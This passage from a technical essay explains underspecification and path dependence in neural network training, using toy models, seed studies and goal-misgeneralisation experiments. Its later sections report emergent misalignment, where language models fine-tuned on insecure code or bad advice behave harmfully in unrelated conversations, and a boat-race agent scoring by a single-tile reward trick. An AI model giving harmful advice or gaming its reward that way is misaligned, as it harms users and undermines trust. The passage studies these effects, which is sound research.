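At *t* = 10, which is 100 steps of size 0.1, the predictions are 0.245 and 0.981, a gap of 0.74. At *t* = 50 the gap is 0.013. Both predictions approach 0.392, slightly below 0.4 because weight decay shrinks the weights and leaves a small error on the training example. So whether this setup is path-dependent depends on when training stops.

Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved the core of this result, that weight decay in a linear network suppresses irrelevant components by selecting the smallest weights that solve the problem. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, extend the analysis to a broad class of losses. When weight decay is weak, with strength λ, training first fits the data almost as if there were no decay, and after a time of order 1/λ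 it drifts slowly towards smaller weights. In the two-weight model, errors on the training example shrink as e^(−5.1*t*), 51 times faster than the effect of the early phase, so stopping as soon as the loss levels off would preserve nearly all of that effect.

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reaches a similar conclusion, proving that in the limit of very small steps and very weak decay, training after memorisation minimises the size of the weights among zero-loss solutions. Both papers propose this drift as an explanation of grokking. It would account for the long delay, since the network can fit its training data early while its weights still have far to move.

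With squared weights, a temporary penalty has a permanent effect. Suppose we start at 0.0001 again and apply weight decay of 0.1 to *v*₁ and *v*₂ until *t* = 10. Because *v*₁² + *v*₂² = *w*₁ + *w*₂, this amounts to an L1 penalty on the weights. The run ends where it would have ended if it had started from 0.0000135, so after the penalty is removed, the test prediction settles at 0.0037 instead of 0.010. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, prove more generally that regularisation changes the geometry of later training even after it is switched off. They recommend using this effect deliberately, and report better generalisation in some experiments.

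### A second example

If we add a second training example, with input (1, 1) and answer 1.5, only the weights (0.5, 1) fit both examples, so the near-optimal set shrinks to a single point. Without weight decay, gradient descent on plain weights reaches this point from any start and after any early phase of training. Gradient descent on squared weights also reaches it if both weights start above zero. The procedures still differ in inductive bias, but there is only one solution for them to reach.

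This holds at convergence, which can take a long time. With (1, 1) as the second input, the gap between the two histories eventually halves every 4.8 units of *t*. With (2, 1.1) and the answer 2.1, the solution is again (0.5, 1), but the gap halves only every 177 units because the two training inputs are almost parallel. The model also remains underspecified if a small training error is acceptable, since moving along the old line until the test prediction is off by 1 adds only 0.01 to the squared error on the new example.

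### Which facts imply which

Different but equally good outcomes imply underspecification, as the runs that ended at (1, 0) and (0, 2) illustrate.

Underspecification does not imply path dependence. With weight decay and enough training time, every training history leads to a test prediction of 0.392, even though a whole line of weight pairs still fits the training data perfectly.

Path dependence can also occur without underspecification, if some runs get stuck at a worse loss. In the two-example problem with squared weights, the slopes for *v*₁ and *v*₂ are proportional to *v*₁ and *v*₂, so a run that starts with both at exactly zero never moves. Woodworth and colleagues note this problem, which is one reason they use differences of squares. The stuck run predicts 0 for everything, while a run with a positive start reaches (0.5, 1). An ordinary test would show that only the second run works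 well.

History can still matter when the bias is strong. Squared weights that start at 0.0001 always end near the sparse solution after ordinary training. But if training begins with the input (0, 1) and the answer 2, *w*₂ rises to 2, while *w*₁ has zero gradient and stays at 0.0001. Training on the main example then changes almost nothing, and the test prediction remains close to 2.

The table lists the combinations. Its last two columns give the standard deviation of the test prediction across random starts and the gap between the two early phases described above, except in the bottom row.

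| Case | Underspecified? | Bias | Variation between runs | Effect of early phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example, starts of spread 1 | Yes | Weak | 0.89 | 2 |
| One example, starts of spread 0.01 | Yes | Strong | 0.009 | 2 |
| The same with weight decay, at *t* = 10 | Yes | Strong | 0.003 | 0.74 |
| The same with weight decay, at convergence | Yes | Decisive | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent examples, plain weights, at convergence | No | Nothing to choose | 0 | 0 |
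| Two independent examples, squared weights | No | Nothing to choose | Large if some runs start at zero | Large if it sets both weights to zero |

### Where real networks differ

Some networks come close to the linear case. Woodworth and colleagues explain that when the starting weights are large enough, a network's output changes almost linearly with its weights during training, and gradient descent again finds the solution nearest to its start, by a suitable measure of distance. Evron and colleagues make the same point when discussing how their results extend to deep networks. Outside this regime, networks differ from the linear case in four important ways.

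Real training can amplify small disturbances, but the plain two-weight model without decay does not. Nudging its weights at any moment changes the final test prediction by at most 0.89 times the size of the nudge, and the effect is the same whether the nudge comes early or late. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that even extremely small perturbations early in training reliably made otherwise identical networks diverge, and that this sensitivity fell rapidly as training continued. One therefore can't assume that a small starting spread will lead to low run-to-run variation in a deep network.

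D'Amour and colleagues analysed a very wide two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training finds the minimum-norm solution for the second. The inductive bias is as definite as in the two-weight model, but it acts on different random features in each run. Any two such networks have practically the same error on unshifted inputs, but a small shift chosen to harm one of them roughly triples its error and barely affects the other's.

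The effect of history may fade less smoothly. If we apply weight decay of 0.1 during the main phase to the parameters of the squared-weight run that began with (0, 1), the tiny weight *w*₁ grows by about a fifth per unit of time, which is invisible at first. At *t* = 35 the test prediction is still about 1.75, whereas plain weights with the same history would have reached 0.44. Anyone who measured the squared-weight run at *t* = 20 would probably have judged the effect permanent, although it eventually disappears.

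Nobody can solve a deep network's equations to find out whether a difference will last, so researchers have to train networks and measure. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, ran a close counterpart of the two histories on handwritten digits. Pairs of small convolutional networks started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same batches of all ten digits, without weight decay. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis complain that reports often don't say whether the optimiser's running averages were reset between phases. Mutlu did reset them, so the earlier phases could affect later training only through the weights.

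In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They still disagreed on about 3% of test digits, and their internal features differed by 0.139 on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the difference in features was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000, so it showed no sign of shrinking. The difference also appeared when the early phases contained the same ten digits and differed only in whether the pictures were upright or rotated.

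Linear readouts trained on the two networks' features with 500 labelled examples per digit performed almost equally well, so much of the difference lay in how the networks encoded the same information. The tests also used digits of the kind seen in training, so they don't show how far the networks would diverge on unfamiliar inputs. Kwok and colleagues found that tiny early perturbations are enough to separate two runs, so the score of 0.139 needs to be compared with scores for pairs that learned the digits in the same order and differed only in how the examples were shuffled.

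## Which experiments can tell the three apart

Every experiment on this subject changes something about training, keeps the rest the same and compares the resulting networks. The conclusion it supports depends on what the experimenter changed. For instance, retraining with new seeds measures how often a setup produces each outcome, but it can't reveal good solutions that the setup never produces.

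### Retraining with new seeds

One kind of experiment repeats training with the same architecture, data and optimiser settings, but gives each run new starting weights, a new data order or both. D'Amour and colleagues did this with image networks, and McCoy and colleagues did it when fine-tuning BERT. Pretraining takes far more compute to repeat, but van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled 50 pretraining runs of language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights.

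Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds of the same size. To compare individual answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa between models trained with different seeds settled at about 0.5. If models pick each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The seed therefore changed many answers while barely changing the score. But these small models get many questions wrong, and two models guessing at a hard question will often guess differently. To show that they follow different rules, an experiment needs questions to which those rules give different answers, like the sentence pairs McCoy and colleagues used.

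Two of the 50 runs, both among the ten largest models, had outlying accuracy and sudden spikes in their loss. Runs can also diverge, meaning that their loss rises sharply and stays high. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four runs that differed only in their seed, two of which diverged. A diverged network lies outside the near-optimal set, so this is evidence of path dependence but not of underspecification. Experimenters have to compare ordinary performance before they interpret any other difference between seeds.

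The point at which training stops also affects how much models trained with different seeds differ. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far models' next-token predictions differed across seeds. The predictions quickly grew alike, then moved sharply apart. Larger models later slowly converged again, faster as size increased, but smaller ones never did. Comparing larger models in the middle of training could therefore exaggerate how much the finished models vary.

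### How many runs are enough

If a setup produces some outcome with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an outcome occurs in 5% of training runs, there is about a 60% chance that it won't appear in ten runs and an 8% chance that it won't appear in fifty. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For an outcome that occurs in 1% of runs, it takes 299.

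By the same formula, if *n* runs show no case of an outcome, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* for large *n*, at 95% confidence. In the study of noisy data, none of 20 seeds diverged on clean text at any model size, which is consistent with a true divergence rate of up to 14%. A single run without the outcome rules out only rates above 95%, at the same confidence level.

Developers of frontier models are usually in that position, because they train each model once. Academic researchers face the same constraint at smaller scales. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a short initial phase of training on artificial data, and most of its results come from single runs because of the compute required. In a check with three seeds, the extra phase improved the average test score by 1.7 to 1.9 points every time, while its effect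 on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Three seeds are enough to show that the average gain was not a fluke of one run, but there is an 86% chance that none of them would show an outcome that occurs in 5% of runs.

Estimating ordinary noise takes less compute if we compare the last few checkpoints (saved copies) of a single run instead of training many models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports ten models with a billion weights each, trained with different starting weights and data orders. The resulting noise in benchmark scores correlated strongly with the fluctuation between the last few checkpoints of a single run (*R*² = 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). One run can therefore indicate which benchmarks are noisy, but its checkpoints can't show that one run in twenty would reach a different solution.

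### One source of randomness at a time

A new seed usually changes several things at once. To separate their effects, Apicella and colleagues trained 100 networks per condition, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the batches, or only the dropout, which switches off a random half of certain units at each training step. In a fourth condition, everything varied. The table gives the mean test accuracy and standard deviation for three of their five datasets, with 32 examples per batch. ISOLET contains recordings of spoken letters, Waveform contains artificial signals, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs.

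| What varied | ISOLET | Waveform | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 86.2% ± 1.6 | 84.5% ± 1.3 | 86.7% ± 0.3 |
| Batch order | 86.4% ± 1.2 | 83.2% ± 1.2 | 86.6% ± 0.3 |
| Dropout | 86.3% ± 0.9 | 83.2% ± 1.0 | 86.8% ± 0.3 |
| All three | 86.4% ± 1.5 | 84.3% ± 1.2 | 86.7% ± 0.4 |

For each condition, Apicella and colleagues counted the networks whose accuracy was within a given tolerance of the best network's, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They also measured ambiguity, the share of test examples on which at least two of those networks disagreed. On the non-image datasets, varying the starting weights often produced the fewest networks within tolerance and the most disagreement among them. Varying the batch order or dropout tended to produce more such networks, with less disagreement. Varying everything gave results mostly similar to varying the starting weights.

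This is not a paradox, because the size of these sets does not measure underspecification. All four conditions used the same architecture and data, so they share one near-optimal set *F*\*, and the counts describe the samples that training drew from it. A hundred copies of a single network would form the largest possible set but never disagree. Apicella and colleagues acknowledge that their sets contain only the solutions their training procedures reached.

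The choice of source made less difference on the image datasets. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and typically stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The 50% figure is higher than the disagreement between any two networks because ambiguity counts a photograph if any pair among up to 100 networks disagrees about it. The limit from Marx and colleagues' work also applies here, so two networks with 86.5% accuracy can disagree on at most 27% of the photographs.

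Results from this design also depend on the values chosen for the sources held fixed. In the two conditions that varied only batch order or only dropout, all 100 networks had the same starting weights. On Waveform, both conditions averaged about a point below those with varied starts, so the shared start was probably slightly poor. Training from another start might also have been more or less sensitive to batch order. Repeating the experiment from several fixed starts would show how much the choice of start matters.

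Total variation also can't be reliably divided into shares for each source, because the sources' separate effects may not add up. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that small language models disagreed only about 4% more when both data order and starting weights varied than when only starting weights varied. Data order could still have a large effect by itself. If either source is enough to make two runs diverge, adding the other will change little. This is plausible because Kwok and colleagues made two runs diverge by altering a single weight early in training.

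### Reversing earlier phases

In this design, two networks start from identical weights, go through phases A and B in opposite orders, and then train on identical batches in a final phase C. Phase C is needed because each network would otherwise tend to do best on whatever it was trained on last. Any difference that remains after phase C must come from the order of the earlier phases.

Mutlu's experiment with handwritten digits followed this plan, and the pairs that matched in accuracy still had an average feature difference of 0.139. Feature difference is one minus the average similarity of two inner layers. Two layers are similar if pictures with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other.

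Mutlu gives no comparable score for two ordinary seeds or for pairs that learned the digits in the same order, so the experiment shows that a change in history left a trace, but not that reversing the tasks did more than any other disturbance would have done. The quantity one needs is:

effect of order = average difference between opposite orders − average difference between runs with the same order

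If same-order pairs also scored about 0.14, this would be close to zero.

One of Mutlu's other results does suggest that order itself has an effect. When new linear readouts were trained on only 50 labelled examples per digit, the networks trained on 0 to 4 first did about half a percentage point better on average, and better in 15 of the 20 pairs. A disturbance that favoured neither network in a pair would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The evidence is weak, though, because Mutlu tried several amounts of data and the advantage nearly vanished with 500 examples per digit.

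Mutlu also looked for a mechanism. A standard unit outputs zero for any negative input and passes back no gradient, so it can remain inactive. When Mutlu replaced these units with ones that let a small signal through, the difference after 50,000 updates fell in all five pairs, from an average of 0.155 to 0.115. This fits the idea that inactive units help preserve the effects of early training, although five pairs would all move in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The paper is a single-author preprint about a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, so its figures may not carry over to larger systems.

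### Branching from a checkpoint

Branching shows when in training a difference arises. The experimenter trains one network to a chosen point, copies it and continues training the copies separately. Kwok and colleagues made a single small perturbation to one copy and then trained both on identical batches, so any further separation comes from training amplifying that perturbation. In earlier experiments, Frankle and others trained the copies on different batches from the branching point onwards. That version measures how much ordinary training would still vary from there, because every new batch adds another difference.

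In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) perturbed the weights of a 77-million-weight language model once, at step 2,000 of 5,000, by an amount on the order of 10⁻⁵. After another 200 steps, the perturbed and unperturbed copies had nearly the same loss, but their most likely next token differed 35.7% of the time. On a test with two options per question, 28 of 200 answers had changed while accuracy stayed at 56%, so 14 must have gone from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. The same perturbation at step 4,000 changed none of these answers.

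Accuracy of 56% is barely better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues found that the changes were concentrated where the model was nearly undecided. The result is good evidence that training amplified a tiny difference but weaker evidence that the copies had learned different rules. In a model with about 1.5 billion weights, only 2.3% of the top predictions changed. Across ten checkpoints, step size alone correlated better with how far the copies' updates eventually separated (0.98) than did the score Liu and colleagues propose for finding sensitive checkpoints (0.64), so the sensitive periods may largely be those in which training takes big steps. Perturbing the optimiser's running averages had about as much effect as perturbing the weights, so anyone who branches a run has to copy those averages too.

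Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used different batches after the branching point and compared the branches with fully independent runs. They measured disagreement by how much combining the models' predictions lowers the loss, which is zero if the models all agree. If *b* is the amount of training before the branch and *T* the total, the share of the independent runs' disagreement that branching loses is approximately:

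share lost ≈ 0.857 × (*b*/*T*)^0.445

Branching after an eighth of training removes about 34% of the disagreement, and branching halfway removes about 63%. Copies made at the last step are identical, so branching there should remove 100%, but the formula gives 85.7%, so it must fail near the end of training.

The first half of a run therefore determines much of what would otherwise differ between seeds. But late branches also have less training left to diverge, so the network may not be limited to one solution by then. Either way, the result fits McCoy and colleagues' conjecture about repeating BERT's pretraining. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them.

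### Building alternatives directly

In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) start from a finished network and construct a different solution, whereas all the designs so far rely on training to produce one. They look for directions in which the weights can move with almost no effect on the outputs, take a small step in one of them, correct any drift in the outputs with a few steps of gradient descent, and repeat. In the two-weight model, this would mean moving along the line of perfect solutions. The experimenter can also steer the search, for example towards networks with very different internal features.

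On a simple memory task, undirected searches found networks that differed from the original about as much as ten independently trained seeds did. Steered searches found networks that differed much more, although every network still solved the task with more than 99.9% accuracy. One of the constructed networks lost its stored information when it had to hold it for an unusually long time. The steered searches moved the weights less than the typical distance between seeds, but they showed that ten seeds would have given a poor idea of the range of available solutions.

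Another experiment used a boat-race game in which an agent is supposed to circle a track. The agent earns points for entering certain tiles in the right direction, so it can also score by stepping on and off a single tile. Huang and colleagues successfully trained ten agents to make real progress round the track. They then started from each agent and searched for policies that behaved differently but still earned the points. Three of the ten searches ended with a policy that used the single-tile trick.

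This shows that both strategies fit the points. It does not show that training on the points would produce the trick 30% of the time, because the searches deliberately maximised the difference in behaviour. Direct construction can demonstrate underspecification even when all the seeds agree, but it does not estimate inductive bias. A failed search is only weak evidence against underspecification, because the method explores only the region around one network. A successful search needs checking on new data, because the method preserves the original outputs only approximately and only on a limited set of inputs.

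Huang and colleagues found that wider image networks have a larger share of directions in weight space that leave their outputs nearly unchanged, and they cite earlier work in which larger networks varied less between training runs. Together, these findings suggest that making a network bigger can add alternative solutions while making training more consistent. The evidence is indirect, because some of those directions may lead to networks that compute the same function on every input.

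### One run or the average over runs

Data attribution means tracing a network's behavior, such as a strange mistake, to the training examples that caused it. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers use the name for two different questions. Some ask how the result would change on average if they altered the data, reshuffled it and retrained the network. Others hold the actual training run fixed and ask how each example affected the network it produced.

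A single weight *w* is enough to see how far the answers can differ. Suppose it trains once on each of 100 examples, where an example with target *t* has loss (*w* − *t*)², and the step size is 0.1. Each step then gives:

new *w* = 0.8 × old *w* + 0.2 × *t*

Raising the last example's target by 1 raises the final weight by 0.2. The same change to the example ten places earlier raises it by about 0.02, and a change to the first example has practically no effect. Averaged over all possible orders, however, every example has the same influence, about 0.01. This average is what someone needs when choosing data for future runs, but explaining this network requires knowing which example came last.

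Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat whatever is specific to one seed as noise. If a setup produces the colour rule in 90% of runs, that frequency describes the setup's inductive bias but does not explain why a particular network learned the shape rule instead. Finding out would require replaying that network's training run and changing one part of it at a time.

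### From observation to conclusion

| Observation | Permitted conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds score alike on ordinary tests but behave differently on other inputs | The setup is underspecified, and this behaviour is path-dependent | How a deliberate intervention would change the outcome |
| Seeds differ clearly in ordinary performance | Performance is path-dependent | Whether several equally good solutions exist |
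| All of *n* seeds show the same behaviour | Other behaviours occur in at most about 3/*n* of ordinary runs, at 95% confidence, if *n* is 20 or more | Whether other good solutions exist, and whether an intervention could reach them |
| One of several known good solutions appears far more often than the rest | The setup has an inductive bias towards it | Whether the bias comes from the architecture, the starting weights or the optimiser, and whether it has a closed form |
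| Networks differ when only one source of randomness varies | That source can change the outcome, with the others at their chosen values | Its share of the total variation |
| After a common final phase, opposite-order runs differ more than same-order runs | The earlier order still affects the outcome at that point | Whether the effect would fade with more training |
| A tiny perturbation separates two copies that then see identical batches | Training amplifies differences from that checkpoint | Whether the copies follow different rules |
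| Late branches agree while independent runs differ | By the branching point, the run had largely settled the outcome | Which earlier event settled it |
| A constructed network matches the original on ordinary data and differs elsewhere | The setup is underspecified | How often training would produce that network |
| A single trained network shows a behaviour | The setup can produce that behaviour | How often it does so |

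## What experiments on learned goals and dispositions show

Training can leave an agent's goal undetermined, just as it can leave the label of a red circle undetermined. A learned goal is the aim that best predicts a trained system's choices, including in situations absent from training. Researchers look for this goal by putting the system in a situation it didn't encounter in training and recording what it does.

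### A coin at the end of every level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end. Only the coin earned a reward, but an agent that went right earned just as much as one that went for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

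An agent that runs to the right touches many coins by accident, so its failure rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, and so failed in about 41%. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues estimated a baseline by making the coin invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline predicted, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

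A little variety in the training levels changed the goal agents learned. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin far more reliably, and raising that share helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which also replicated CoinRun, agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level found coins anywhere.

The 2% result also indicates that the preference for going right was strong enough to decide between equally rewarded goals, but that a very small difference in reward largely overcame it. If an agent that goes right picks up 55.5% of randomly placed coins in passing, it misses the other 44.5%, which lowers its total reward by roughly 0.9% when 2% of levels are random. Going right would still count as near-optimal at a tolerance of 1%.

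This was not true of every task. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and these agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The CoinRun levels are consistent with several goals, including "go right", "get the coin" and "reach the wall at the end". To test whether the agent was aiming for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different proxies for the coin.

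The experiment is good evidence of underspecification, since agents of the same design can learn either to go right or to get the coin, and both behaviours succeed when the coin is at the end of the level. It is also evidence of an inductive bias towards going right. It provides little evidence about path dependence. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds but give no figures for individual seeds. Including levels with randomly placed coins changed the data throughout training, so it changed the training setup rather than the training history.

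### A thousand agents in one maze

The result of another experiment by Langosco and colleagues did turn out to depend on the seed. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects and simplified the maze, which also cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They then trained over 1,000 agents.

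In the first experiment, 100 agents differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. Most agents remained competent in this test. Trained agents normally took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

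Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the split to the fact that computers store images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can use either to find a yellow line. An agent that relies on the red channel gets no signal from a green line and goes for the gem, while one that relies on the green channel can respond to the line. To test this, they trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and their choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, which suggests that the channel is a large part of the explanation but not all of it.

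Here, equally competent agents trained in the same setup pursued different objects, which is evidence of both underspecification and path dependence. The red-line test had largely hidden this difference. Agents trained from different seeds can therefore agree on one test and still have learned different goals, and a researcher who tests only for colour and shape may miss the feature on which they differ.

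Some outcomes were rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If the true rate of this preference was 1 in 512, an experiment with 100 agents would have an 82% chance of not finding it. The researchers searched many measurements for oddities, so finding some is unsurprising. But each agent faced 1,000 levels per pair, so a strong preference is unlikely to be a measurement error.

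### Goals learned one after another

Changing the seed shows what happens over ordinary training histories, but Brown and Young (2026) changed the history deliberately in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained twelve agents, each to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second goal, which produced 96 two-stage agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They placed every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

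For each second goal, twelve agents had the same final training stage but different first stages. The final stage did not erase the effects of the first, because agents still preferred features of their first goal even when the second goal lacked them. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and also valued crosses.

Brown and Young explain such results with a model in which each feature has a value and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal object raises that object's worth to a fixed target with the smallest possible change to their model's variables. Gradient descent in the two-weight model follows the same rule, since it stops at the perfect fit nearest its starting point.

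In a simplified version, all values start at 0, all features are equally easy to learn, and the target is 1. Training on a red cross then raises "red" and "cross" to 0.5 each. If the agent has already learned to seek red diamonds, a red cross is worth 0.5 before the second stage begins, so "red" and "cross" need to rise by only 0.25 each.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
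| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Reversing the order swaps the values of cross and diamond. With a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no feature, all four features end at 0.5 in either order. The real agents followed the same pattern, with order having strong effects only when the goals shared a feature. In those cases, the newer feature often ended up less valued than if it had come first, whereas forgetting would favour the more recent goal. This fits the mechanism that Hebbar and Hubinger suggested, in which a feature learned early weakens the training signal for others.

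Brown and Young then compared several ways of predicting the preferences of 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Guessing at random had an average error of 0.368. A model that used only the last training stage reduced this to 0.204, one that used both stages but ignored their order reached 0.153, and the full model reached 0.151. So knowing which goals an agent had trained on improved the predictions a good deal, but knowing their order hardly improved them further.

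This comparison may understate the effect of order. Of the 96 two-stage agents, only 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature, and the full set also included many single-stage agents. When Brown and Young fitted the models to single-stage agents and used them to predict two-stage ones, the gap widened, with 0.202 against 0.185. They acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

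They conclude that the values of reinforcement learning agents are path-dependent. If the first stage of training counts as history, the results are evidence of sensitivity to intervention, although replacing half of an agent's training is a large intervention. The results don't show how much runs vary, because each agent was trained with only one seed. The main patterns are averages over many agents, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference between two individual agents could come from their seeds.

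The experiment also shows how much an inductive bias depends on the setup. Brown and Young's single-stage agents generalised more by shape than by colour, the opposite of what the first maze experiments suggested. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In language models, researchers more often study dispositions, such as a tendency to give harmful advice. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that a survey of experts before the result was published showed it was highly unexpected.

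Training examples of bad medical advice are consistent with at least two dispositions. A model trained on them might give bad advice only about medicine, or it might behave badly in general. Both dispositions produce the same answers on those examples.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared these two solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning led to the general one. They obtained the narrow one by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's answers on other subjects. This shows that the narrow solution was available, so the original setup was underspecified. Two properties of the general solution could explain why training led to it. It achieved a lower loss for a given size of change to the weights, and it was more robust to random changes in the weights.

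Researchers can measure both properties in finished models, so this is a candidate for a closed-form bias, similar to the preference for small weights in the two-weight model. Establishing it as a rule would require using such measurements to predict which of two solutions training will produce in new cases.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several such penalties during fine-tuning on harmful code, legal, medical and security data. It measures bad behaviour separately on the trained subject and on general questions, and tests whether the model can still learn harmless tasks. Judging a penalty requires all of these measurements. If general misbehaviour falls but the narrow kind remains, the model has learned a narrow solution, but if both fall, the penalty may simply have stopped the model from learning.

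What a model learned earlier may affect how far the misbehaviour spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial tasks in five domains. The researchers fine-tuned a well-behaved model on misaligned answers from one domain and measured misalignment in the others. Misalignment spread much more from tasks the original model had performed accurately than from tasks it had learned less reliably. However, there were only six tasks, and they may have differed in other ways too. To test path dependence directly, researchers could teach the same task well to one model and badly to another, then fine-tune both on the same data.

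Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow fine-tuning did produce misalignment, but the outcome was highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the data. At first, a few well-behaved examples appeared to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this was mainly due to the length of the responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the meaning, further training could again move the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The first result alone might have suggested that the earlier training had almost no lasting effect. Measuring how long a disposition lasts therefore requires later data that differ from the earlier data only in the respect being studied.

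An average rate of misaligned answers is also weak evidence of how much runs vary. If fine-tuned models give misaligned answers to 20% of questions on average, every run might produce a model that does so 20% of the time, or one run in five might produce a model that always does. The outcome is strongly path-dependent only in the second case, and researchers need separate results for each seed to tell the two apart.

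### What a model brings from pretraining

A fine-tuned model's disposition could come from pretraining or from fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate these sources for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people and are unrelated to inductive bias. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what percentage to allocate to some purpose, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. A model shows the bias if it names a higher figure in the second case.

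They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Three seeds per combination gave twelve runs, and they represented each finished model by its list of bias scores. Models fine-tuned on the same data should have had similar lists if the instruction data determined the biases, while models that started from the same pretrained model should have had similar lists if the pretrained model determined them.

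| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The pretrained model had more influence than the instruction data. Models that shared a pretrained model were about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models that shared instruction data. The grouping by pretrained model was statistically significant. When the researchers scored each scenario separately, the grouping by instruction data was also significant, but weaker. But the groups overlapped considerably, and much of the difference between models remained even when they shared a pretrained model.

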